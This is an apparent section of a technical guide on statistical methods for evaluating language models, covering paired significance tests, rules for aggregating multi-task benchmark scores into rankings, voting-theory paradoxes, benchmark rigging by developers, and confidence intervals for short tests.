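This test has several versions. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses the approximation χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. In the example, this gives χ² = 2.7 and again *p* = 0.10. The "mid-*p*" version, which Arawjo made the default for pass/fail data in *evalstats*, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives *p* = 0.07. The *evalci* software switches from the exact test to the approximation at 25 disagreements.

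The assumption of independence can fail. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B on lemmatization (reducing words to their dictionary forms), and counts each token as one observation. Tokens from the same sentence may well be easy or hard together, and if so, the true *p*-values are larger than the calculated ones.

McNemar's test also needs exactly one result per model per item. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, address cases where systems and human raters give several responses per item. Their null hypothesis is that both systems' responses come from the same distribution. To simulate it, they pool the two systems' responses to each item and draw two new sets from the pool.

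### The Mann-Whitney test and the probability of superiority

The Mann-Whitney test compares two separate sets of results, such as when the models answered different items. The analyst compares every result of model A with every result of model B, counting 1 when A's is higher and ½ when they tie. Dividing the total, *U*, by the number of comparisons gives the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random result of A beats a random result of B, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% means that neither model tends to score higher.

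The null hypothesis is that both models' scores come from the same distribution, and the test assumes that all the scores are independent. The test uses only the order of the pooled scores, so applying the same increasing rescaling to all of them doesn't change the *p*-value. This is why Williams's comparison of pet owners gave the same *p*-value with either coding of the answers. If A's scores stochastically dominate B's, the probability of superiority is at least 50%, but a probability of at least 50% doesn't imply stochastic dominance.

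When two models are scored on the same items, the probability of superiority can be close to 50% even if one model consistently scores higher. Suppose that B scores 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 on ten items, and A scores exactly one point more on each. A wins every item, so the sign test gives *p* = 0.002. But the probability of superiority is only 55%, because scores vary far more between items than between models. An analyst who reports that "A beats B 55% of the time" has to state whether each comparison is between scores on the same item.

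### The cost of discarding magnitude

In the ten-item example, the sign test and the signed-rank test would each give the same result whether B won the tenth item by 2 points or by 2,000. This insensitivity is an advantage if A's 20-point loss came from a broken grader. But if A gave dangerous help on that item, both tests give little weight to the most important result in the table.

More items don't necessarily solve this. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) proves that as the number of items *n* grows, the signed-rank test loses all power to detect an effect confined to a share of items that shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. For 10,000 items, 1/√*n* is 1%. This is not a sharp cut-off, because the result is asymptotic, but failures on a much smaller share of items would be hard to detect however bad they were.

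Using a *t* test doesn't solve the problem of a single catastrophic failure. If A wins nine items by 1 point and loses the tenth by *x*, then *t* = (9 − *x*)/(1 + *x*), which stays above −1 however large *x* is. Even a loss of a million points gives *p* = 0.34, because the loss increases the standard error as it lowers the mean. The change in the mean is still visible, and a reader who sees it will look for the reason. The analyst should report rare, severe failures directly.

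Ignoring the size of differences can also produce a cycle in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose each of three models is equally likely to score any of the values listed for it.

| Model | Possible results | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

P beats Q in five of the nine possible pairings: P's 9 beats all three of Q's results, and its 2 and 4 each beat Q's 1. Q also beats R in five of nine, and R beats P in five of nine. This is the same cycle as in nontransitive dice, and collecting more data would not remove it. With 900 independent results per model in these proportions, all three differences would be significant in a Mann-Whitney test (*p* < 0.001), although the means are equal.

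Comparing models by which one wins more items can produce a cycle. If model A scores 2, 3 and 1 on three items, model B scores 1, 2 and 3, and model C scores 3, 1 and 2, then A beats B on two items, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Comparing means can't produce a cycle, because each model has a single mean.

### Rank tests as the default choice

Arawjo prefers nonparametric methods because language models' results, such as passes, grades and scores between 0 and 1, rarely follow a normal distribution. By default, evalstats uses the signed-rank test to compare two models on graded or continuous scores. One argument for this test is that a few extreme items can't dominate the result.

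The loss of power is often small. When differences are normal and samples are large, the signed-rank test is about 95% (3/π) as efficient as the *t* test, according to *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017). To match the power of a *t* test with 100 items, the signed-rank test would need about 105 and the sign test about 157. When extreme differences are common, the signed-rank test does better than the *t* test. In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores from real benchmarks, the sign test detected 64% of the differences, the signed-rank test 70% and the *t* test 73%.

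With very few observations, a rank test may be unable to reach significance. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares classifiers of Reddit comments, tests the models both on 900 individual predictions and on five paired summary scores. With five pairs, the two-sided signed-rank *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, even when one model scores higher in every pair, so the analysis of summary scores could not have found a significant difference at the 5% level.

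*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses the signed-rank test to compare scores on 53 linguistic puzzles before and after context is deleted. It gives the usual reason, which is that with so few puzzles the differences might not be normal. Urbano, who studies search engine evaluation, argues that this reasoning is mistaken. The *t* test needs only the mean of the differences to be roughly normal, and the mean gets closer to normal as the number of items grows. Only two of the 25 statistics textbooks that Urbano reviewed placed the assumption on the mean. The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically, and that assumption doesn't become less important with more data.

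Urbano simulated differences with a true mean of zero. When the distribution was asymmetric, tests at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis at the following rates.

| Items | *t* test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

Heavy tails, coarse scores and multiple peaks did little harm to either test with 50 items or more. Only extreme asymmetry in small samples caused problems for the *t* test, raising its error rate to about 10% with 50 items. Urbano also examined 53,703 pairs of real search systems and found that asymmetric differences were common.

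Whether the rejections in the right-hand column are errors depends on the estimand. Suppose that A wins 90% of items by 1 point and loses 10% by 9 points. The mean difference is zero, so it is wrong to conclude that A has the higher average, although A does usually win. In large samples, the signed-rank test detects whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more often above zero than below it, and here it is above zero 81% of the time. Few people who evaluate models want to know that quantity. An analyst interested in average performance can use the *t* test, and one interested in how often A wins can use the sign test.

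The signed-rank test is easier to justify when it is realistic that the two conditions don't differ at all. Deleting a piece of context, for example, might have no effect on a model's answers, and the differences would then be symmetric around zero. Two separately trained models are unlikely to be interchangeable in this way.

Arawjo's simulations don't test Urbano's objection. To create cases with no true difference from real benchmark data, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item. This makes the differences symmetric, so the simulations can't reveal a failure caused by asymmetry. Permutation tests may be a better alternative. Urbano notes that in earlier studies these tests stayed close to the intended error rate on data like those from search evaluations, though nobody had yet tested how asymmetry affects them in the same way.

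Even when the test stays the same, the result depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used paired *t* tests to compare 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The tests clearly separated the models when they treated each answer as an observation, but when they treated each subject as one, the models' plausible ranks overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth.

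### Choosing the test after looking at the data

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a system that handles evaluations with up to millions of examples and automatically recommends a test. It recommends McNemar's test for pass/fail metrics, the *t* test for continuous metrics that look normal in samples of more than 30, the signed-rank test for ordinal metrics and for continuous ones that don't look normal, and a permutation test for more complicated metrics. It checks normality with the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data come from a normal distribution. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) also recommends checking normality before choosing a test.

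Choosing a test based on a normality check is a case of what Gelman and Loken called forking paths, since different data would have led to a different analysis. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured the effect with pairs of independent samples from the same skewed distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. With 30 observations per sample, the *t* test gave 4.7% false positives when applied to every pair, and 17% when applied only to pairs in which both samples had passed a normality check at the 10% level. Samples from a skewed distribution that happen to look normal are unusual, and the *t* test isn't designed for them.

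The procedure as a whole did better, with error rates within acceptable limits over all pairs, including those that failed the check and were compared with the Mann-Whitney test. But both samples in a pair always came from the same distribution, so the Mann-Whitney null hypothesis was always true. The simulation therefore doesn't cover two models whose score distributions have equal means but different shapes.

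A normality check can also change which hypothesis is tested without the analyst noticing. The ten differences in the example at the start of this section are plainly not normally distributed. An analyst following a rule like Mitra's would therefore use the signed-rank test, and the result would change from a slight lean towards B to a stronger lean towards A.

In very large evaluations, a normality check on thousands of bounded scores will almost always fail, because even small departures from normality become detectable. The rule then selects the signed-rank test at the sample sizes where the *t* test is most reliable and where, in Urbano's simulations, asymmetry did the most damage. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, points out that strict users of the signed-rank test would first have to test for symmetry. It adds that passing such a test wouldn't prove symmetry,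 and that in practice nobody runs one.

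## Combining many tasks into one ranking

Most benchmarks contain several tasks, and a leaderboard has to combine each model's results on them into a single rank. The rule for combining them can determine which model ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the scores. The table below gives invented scores for three new models on five tasks, as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
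|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 88 | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Model B | 56 | 58 | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| Model C | 62 | 64 | 62 | 61 | 11 |

Model A is very good at two of five tasks and poor at the other three. Model B is mediocre at all five. Model C is a little better than B at four tasks and fails the fifth. Each model ranks first under at least one common rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
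|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 58 | 52 | A |
| Geometric mean | 55.3 | 58.0 | 44.0 | B |
| Worst task | 38 | 56 | 11 | B |
| Median | 42 | 58 | 62 | C |
| Interquartile mean | 56.7 | 58.0 | 61.7 | C |
| Mean win rate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C |

### Averaging the scores

The arithmetic mean suits someone who will send a model equal numbers of requests of each kind and cares only about how many it gets right. For that person, A is the best choice. The mean gives a point the same weight on every task, and it lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. If the tasks use different metrics, such as accuracy on one and running time on another, the average has no clear meaning.

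The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the five scores, gives more weight to low scores, so A loses the lead because of its three scores of around 40. The unit of each task cancels out of the comparison, so this mean also works well for ratios to a baseline. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way for 100 forecasting tasks, such as predicting electricity demand or shop sales. It divides each model's error on a task by a simple baseline's error and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. It also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme result can't dominate.

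The median is the middle score. It suits a benchmark in which a few scores may be wrong, for example because of a faulty grader. C's 11 could be anything from 0 to 62 without changing its median. But if the 11 is correct, C is a poor choice for anyone who needs task 5, and its median doesn't show that. On a benchmark with 57 tasks, a model could score zero on 28 of them and still have the highest median.

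The interquartile mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, is the average of the scores that remain after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. (A quarter of five isn't a whole number, so the table follows the common convention of rounding down and drops one score at each end.) Agarwal and colleagues recommended it in 2021 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where a few unusual tasks can dominate an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean usually varies less by chance than the median does, because it averages half of the scores. It is no better than the median at revealing a failure confined to a few tasks.

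Ranking models by their worst task suits a user whose project fails if any part of it fails, and it is appealing in safety work. But it uses only one score per model. If each task has only 50 questions, a model with a true score of 56% could easily get 50% or 62%.

### Counting wins

A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. On task 1, A beats both rivals and gets 1, C beats one and gets 0.5, and B gets 0. Averaging over the five tasks gives 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C.

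Many benchmarks report the average rank instead, with 1 as the best. A's average rank is 2.0, B's is 2.2 and C's is 1.8. Shchur and colleagues prove that average rank and mean win rate always put the models in the same order. With *M* models, the one in place *r* on a task beats *M* − *r* of its *M* − 1 rivals, so its share of wins on that task is

(*M* − *r*)/(*M* − 1) = 1 − (*r* − 1)/(*M* − 1).

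Averaging over tasks replaces *r* with the average rank and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so a lower average rank always means a higher win rate. For C, the win rate is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. The proof also holds with ties if each tied model gets half a win and the tied models are each ranked at the average of their places.

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a model *M* − *r* points for place *r* on each task. C gets 6 points, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so the order is again C, A, B. Bradley-Terry ratings, which come from a statistical model fitted to the wins, also give this order if every model has taken every task.

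Rules of this kind suit tasks with different metrics because they use only the order of the models on each task. Like the sign test, they ignore how much better one model is than another. For example, Shchur and colleagues compared 21 forecasting models, and AutoETS had a slightly higher win rate than LightGBM, 33.0% against 31.8%. But by the geometric mean, AutoETS's errors were 27% larger than the baseline's and LightGBM's were 21% smaller. They publish both measures for every model, which seems wise.

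Voting theory has many other rules. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) provides software for eight rules, including Borda, treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. The others are as follows.

| Rule | What wins | Result for the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | A and C tie |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third | C |
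| Threshold | Fewest last places | C |
| Baldwin | Surviving repeated removal of the model with the lowest Borda count | A |
| Condorcet | Beating every other model on a majority of tasks | No winner |
| Copeland | Most majority wins minus majority losses | All three tie |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat by a majority | A and C tie |

Rofin and colleagues recommend plurality to users who want the best model on individual tasks, and Borda or Dowdall to users who care about every position. They suggest the threshold rule for avoiding weak results, but in the example it picks C, the model with by far the lowest score. This happens because the rule counts last places without considering how poor each result was.

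They also applied these rules to GLUE, an older collection of language tasks whose leaderboard ranks systems by arithmetic mean. All the rules they compared in full kept the same system in first place. But the human baseline rose from 15th by the mean to second under plurality and Dowdall, because people had the best score on several tasks. How far machines had overtaken people on GLUE therefore depended on the rule used to combine the tasks.

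Kemeny consensus chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the task rankings, counting one disagreement each time a task puts two models in the opposite order. It suits someone who wants a full ranking that represents the tasks, not just a winner. In the example, A > C > B and C > B > A tie for the fewest, with six disagreements each. A is first in one and last in the other, so the rule gives little help here. It is also hard to compute, because 22 models have about 10<sup>21</sup> possible rankings. Rofin and colleagues left it out for that reason, and note that software often approximates it with the Borda count.

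### Circular majorities

Several of these rules end in a tie because the majorities form a cycle. A beats C on three of the five tasks, C beats B on four, and B beats A on three. No ranking of the three models can agree with all three majorities, a problem Condorcet described in 1785.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in results from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many language models under the same conditions. The results covered 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They treated each subject as a separate election, with metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. In formal logic, for example, three models had these results.

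| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and outputs are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This makes cycles look more common than they are, because the search covered roughly 30,000 combinations per subject, pairing every set of three models with every set of three metrics out of six, and a single cycle was enough for the subject to count. An analyst who fixes the models and metrics in advance is much less likely to find one.

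### Arrow's theorem

Mean win rate, like the arithmetic mean, never produces a cycle, but the order of two models can depend on a third. In the example, C leads A by 0.6 to 0.5. If the benchmark drops B, A leads C by 0.6 to 0.4 because it beats C on three of the five tasks, although neither model's task scores have changed. B's score lies between theirs on tasks 3 and 4, so C's wins over A on those tasks are each worth two places when B is included and one place when it isn't. Each of A's three wins is worth one place either way.

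In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such trouble is unavoidable. His theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings into one. If there are at least three models and at least two tasks, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of task rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
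- Weak Pareto: if every task puts X above Y, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles every comparison regardless of the others.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether X ranks above Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y.

Under independence, the order of X and Y can depend only on how the two rank against each other on each task. If the rule also treats all tasks alike and favours the model with more wins, it is majority voting, which can produce a circular ranking, as in the example. Arrow's proof also covers rules that treat tasks unequally.

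Majority voting does not always produce a ranking. Mean win rate and Borda lack independence, so adding or removing a model can change the order of the others. The arithmetic mean avoids both problems because it uses scores, which contain more information than rankings. But if A had scored 70 on task 1 instead of 92, its mean would have fallen to 55.6 and B would have ranked first overall, even though no task ranking would have changed. Using the mean therefore assumes that those 22 points matter.

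Gordienko and colleagues measured how often an average of ranks breaks independence. For each MMLU subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15 changed order. In high school world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth overall, below GPT-3.5.

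Adding a system changes the order of the existing ones more often under some rules than others. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. Over 50 repetitions, the order changed an average of about eight times per repetition with Borda and three with Copeland. It never changed with the arithmetic mean.

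### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to cope with every possible combination of rankings, but a real benchmark produces only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues study three conditions, any one of which rules out majority cycles. (The first two also need an odd number of voters.)

- Single-peaked rankings: the analyst can line the models up, for instance by size, so that every metric has one best model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With three models, this means that at least one of them never comes last.
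- Group-separable rankings: every set of three or more models splits into two groups that no metric mixes, so each metric puts one group entirely above the other. With three models, at least one of them never comes in the middle.
- Distance-restricted rankings: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The five tasks in the example break all three conditions. Each model comes last on some task and in the middle on another, and two pairs of models are ordered differently on tasks 1 and 3.

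The argument for single-peaked rankings goes back to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. We sort the metrics by the position of their best model along the line, and take the best model of the middle metric. This model beats any model further right on the middle metric and on every metric whose best model lies to the left, which together make a majority. The same reasoning applies to models further left, so this model beats all the others. Removing it and repeating the argument gives second place, and so on.

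Gordienko and colleagues paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics and checked how often the conditions held across the 3,486 combinations. The table shows the share of combinations in which a condition held on all 57 subjects.

| Condition | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
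| Distance-restricted | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

At least one condition held throughout in 46.5% of combinations. The high figures for accuracy are unsurprising, because the four accuracy metrics are variants of exact match that differ in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. The results also depend on how ties are broken. When the researchers broke them at random instead of alphabetically, the overall figure for single-peaked rankings fell from 40.9% to 30.3%.

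Majority voting often gives a consistent ranking even when none of the conditions holds. Across all combinations and subjects, it did so 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric plus time and length, the share was 80.8%. Consistent rankings were less common with more models. With three metrics, the share fell from 98.3% for three models to 80.0% for nine, which is far fewer models than many public leaderboards list. With nine models and four metrics, it was 58.5%.

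For that reason, Gordienko and colleagues advise analysts to test the majorities directly if the conditions fail. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the analyst reports it. If they don't, but one model beats all the others, the analyst reports that model. Otherwise, the analyst reports the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning experiments. Only four datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single classifier that beat the rest. For 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest group left out at least one classifier. In the five-task example, the procedure rules out no models, because the smallest such group contains all three.

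### Disagreement between tasks and the choice of rivals

Zhang and Hardt (2024) describe a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. Varied tasks give a fuller picture of the models, but the more the rankings differ from task to task, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding another model. If every task ranked the models identically, adding a model could not change the order of two others, but there would also be little reason to run more than one task.

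The choice of rivals can affect significance tests too. Demšar (2006), in a widely used guide to comparing classifiers, recommended tests based on average ranks. One of them, the Nemenyi test, counts two models as different if their average ranks differ by more than

*q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)),

where *k* is the number of models, *N* is the number of tasks and *q* comes from a table.

Suppose that model X beats model Y on 14 of 30 tasks and Y beats X on the other 16. If they are the only models compared, their average ranks differ by 0.07 in Y's favour, below the significance threshold of 0.36. Now add eight models that all score between X and Y on the 14 tasks that X wins, and never between them on the other 16. X's average rank becomes better than Y's by (14 × 9 − 16 × 1)/30 = 3.67 places. The threshold for ten models is 2.47, so X is now significantly better than Y, although Y won more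 often and neither model's results have changed.

Benavoli and colleagues (2016) objected to these tests because of this dependence and recommended tests that use only the two models being compared, such as the sign test. In this example, the sign test gives *p* = 0.86 whatever other models are present.

### Duplicated tasks

The choice of tasks can also bias a ranking. Suppose someone adds a sixth task to the five in the example, so similar to task 5 that the models get the same scores on both. B now has the highest arithmetic mean, 58 against 56.3 for A and 45.2 for C. All three models tie with a win rate of 0.5, and a second copy of task 5 would put B ahead on win rate too. The copies add no information about the models, but they make one skill count twice and then three times.

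The obvious remedy for an exact copy is to split the weight of the original between the two. Real tasks are rarely exact copies, though, and designers usually choose weights by hand. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose calculating the weights from the distances between tasks, where a small distance means that two tasks are similar. Their main requirements are these:

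- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weights, and nearly identical tasks get nearly equal weights.
- A small change to a task changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of tasks far away from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that these requirements conflict with a stronger one, that a cluster of near-copies always has the same total weight as a single task in its place. For example, if one task stands alone and three others form a tight cluster, the cluster should get about half of the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, that pair counts as one task, so the third gets 1/4 and the pair get 1/8 each. The third then has twice the weight of either of the others, even when the cluster is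 so small that all three are nearly identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore allow the weights near a new copy to shift, and prove that suitable weights exist when each task is a point in Euclidean space.

The designer still has to decide how far apart two tasks are. The method replaces a choice of weights with a choice of distance, which is easier to defend if the designer fixes it before seeing the models' results.

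A simpler approach is to sort the tasks into groups and give each group the same total weight. Shchur and colleagues tried this with their 100 forecasting tasks, which include many on energy and retail and few on nature. When they weighted the seven domains equally, the ranking of the 12 main models by win rate changed only in that the seventh and eighth, which had been almost level, swapped places. When they instead gave equal weight to each frequency of data, from minutes to years, the top four stayed in place, but a combination of classical statistical methods overtook a neural network. Checks like these show whether a result depends on the mix of tasks.

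### Training for the test

Developers can also influence a ranking by training a model on the benchmark's own tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would need to train a given model on for it to rank first. The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

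They calculated this for each of 22 models on MMLU and each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks.

| Rule | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks, partly because a perfect score on a task counts no more than a narrow first place. Under the arithmetic mean, every point above the nearest rival helps make up for weak results on other tasks.

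This advantage doesn't always hold. In the five-task example, training model B on just one task would be enough to put it first by either the arithmetic mean or mean win rate. It would take training on two tasks for model B to beat both rivals by majority, and on three for it to have the highest median.

Cheating is more worrying near the top of a leaderboard than for the typical model, because developers there have more to gain from it. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of the models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority therefore offered the most protection against cheating by developers of models this close to the top. Pairwise majority can fail to produce a winner, but on both benchmarks one model beat every other on a majority of tasks.

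The assumptions favour the developer. In practice, leaked questions may raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how well cheating would work.

HELM has used both main rules. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it began with mean win rate because its tasks use different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025 a newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score because win rates depend on which models are compared and can shift with small differences in scores. With the mean score, the order of any two models no longer depends on the other models, but the mean was also much easier to manipulate in both sets of data.

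## Error bars and significance tests

Under any ranking rule, a different set of questions might have produced a different order of models. Confidence intervals and significance tests estimate how much of a model's lead could be due to the chance selection of questions. The usual methods agree closely on benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, but on short benchmarks they can give very different answers from the same results.

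### Thirty successes in thirty trials

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Anthropic's guide recommends this interval in its summary of a 2024 paper by Evan Miller. For pass/fail items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of items. If a model passes all 30 items, *p* is 1 and the standard error is 0, so the interval has no width.

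Here are five 95% intervals for that result and for a model that passes 27 of 30.

| Method | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 79.3% to 100.7% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 76.7% to 100% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| Exact binomial | 88.4% to 100% | 73.5% to 97.9% |
| Bayesian | 88.8% to 99.9% | 74.2% to 96.4% |

- The bootstrap draws 30 results at random from the 30 observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the means. If the sample contains no failures, no draw can contain one.
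- The Wilson interval contains every true rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but it calculates the standard error from θ instead of *p*. When *p* = 1, the condition becomes θ ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1.96²), which is 30/33.84.
- The exact binomial interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson, leaves out a rate only if a result at least as high, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. A model with pass rate θ passes all 30 items with probability θ<sup>30</sup>, which reaches 2.5% at θ = 88.4%.
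- The Bayesian interval in the table starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*, and the interval is its middle 95%.

If the 30 items were harmful requests and each success was a refusal, the normal approximation would suggest that the model never helps, while the Wilson interval would include rates of helping as high as 11%.

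### How often the intervals contain the true value

A model with a true pass rate of 97% has a 40% chance of passing every item on a 30-item test, and when it does, the normal interval misses the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how common such misses are. They drew 100 true accuracies at random from 0% to 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95%, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

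This design favours the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, such as one in which models mostly do well, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as normal intervals. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but give no exact cut-off because it depends on the data. Bayesian intervals also work for metrics that aren't simple averages, such as F<sub>1</sub>, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

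Arawjo ran a wider set of simulations, with 15 to 100 items scored as pass/fail, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, or as ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals on simulated pass/fail items.

| | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, normal approximation | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| One model, bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
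| One model, Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Difference between two models, bootstrap | 63% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Difference between two models, Bonett-Price | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The bootstrap fails here because it can only reuse results already in the sample. A model with a 98% pass rate has a 74% chance of passing all 15 items in a sample, and the bootstrap interval then has zero width. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap also fell short of 95% coverage on these items. The best of them, a "smooth" version that adds random noise, covered the true value only two to four percentage points more often than the ordinary bootstrap. The smooth version did reach 95% for differences in continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became slightly too wide as the number of items grew.

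These simulations deliberately included extreme cases, such as models that pass only 2% of items. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the bootstrap interval for a difference covered the true value 83% of the time with 15 items and 95.5% with 100. Using the bootstrap is therefore a serious risk with 15 or 30 items, but probably a minor one with 100 ordinary items.

The Bonett-Price interval adds one to the number of questions that only the first model passes, one to the number that only the second passes, and two to the total number of questions, then applies the normal formula. Suppose models A and B answer 20 questions, A alone passes four of them, and they agree on the rest. The normal interval for A's lead runs from 2 to 38 percentage points and the bootstrap interval from 5 to 40, so both suggest a real difference. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −2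 to 39, and the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.125.

Arawjo's advice conflicts with some earlier recommendations. Dragicevic recommended bootstrap intervals to researchers in human-computer interaction, but Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. For the difference between two models on the same pass/fail items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, while Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price. Bonett-Price's lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian interval. Their average coverage was almost the same, but the Bayesian interval detected slightly more of the real differences (24% compared with 20%). Choosing between these two matters much less than avoiding the normal and bootstrap intervals on short tests.

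For the average of continuous scores or ratings, Arawjo recommends calculating a *t* interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back to the original scale. This interval contained the true mean 95% of the time for continuous scores, compared with 91% for both the ordinary *t* interval and the bootstrap.

### Related questions and shared questions

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Anthropic's guide recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. The analyst squares the ordinary standard error, adds

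(1/*n*²) Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *ȳ*)(*y*<sub>j</sub> − *ȳ*),

and takes the square root. Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the score on question *i*, *ȳ* is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions about the same passage. If a model tends to get such questions right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the interval widens.

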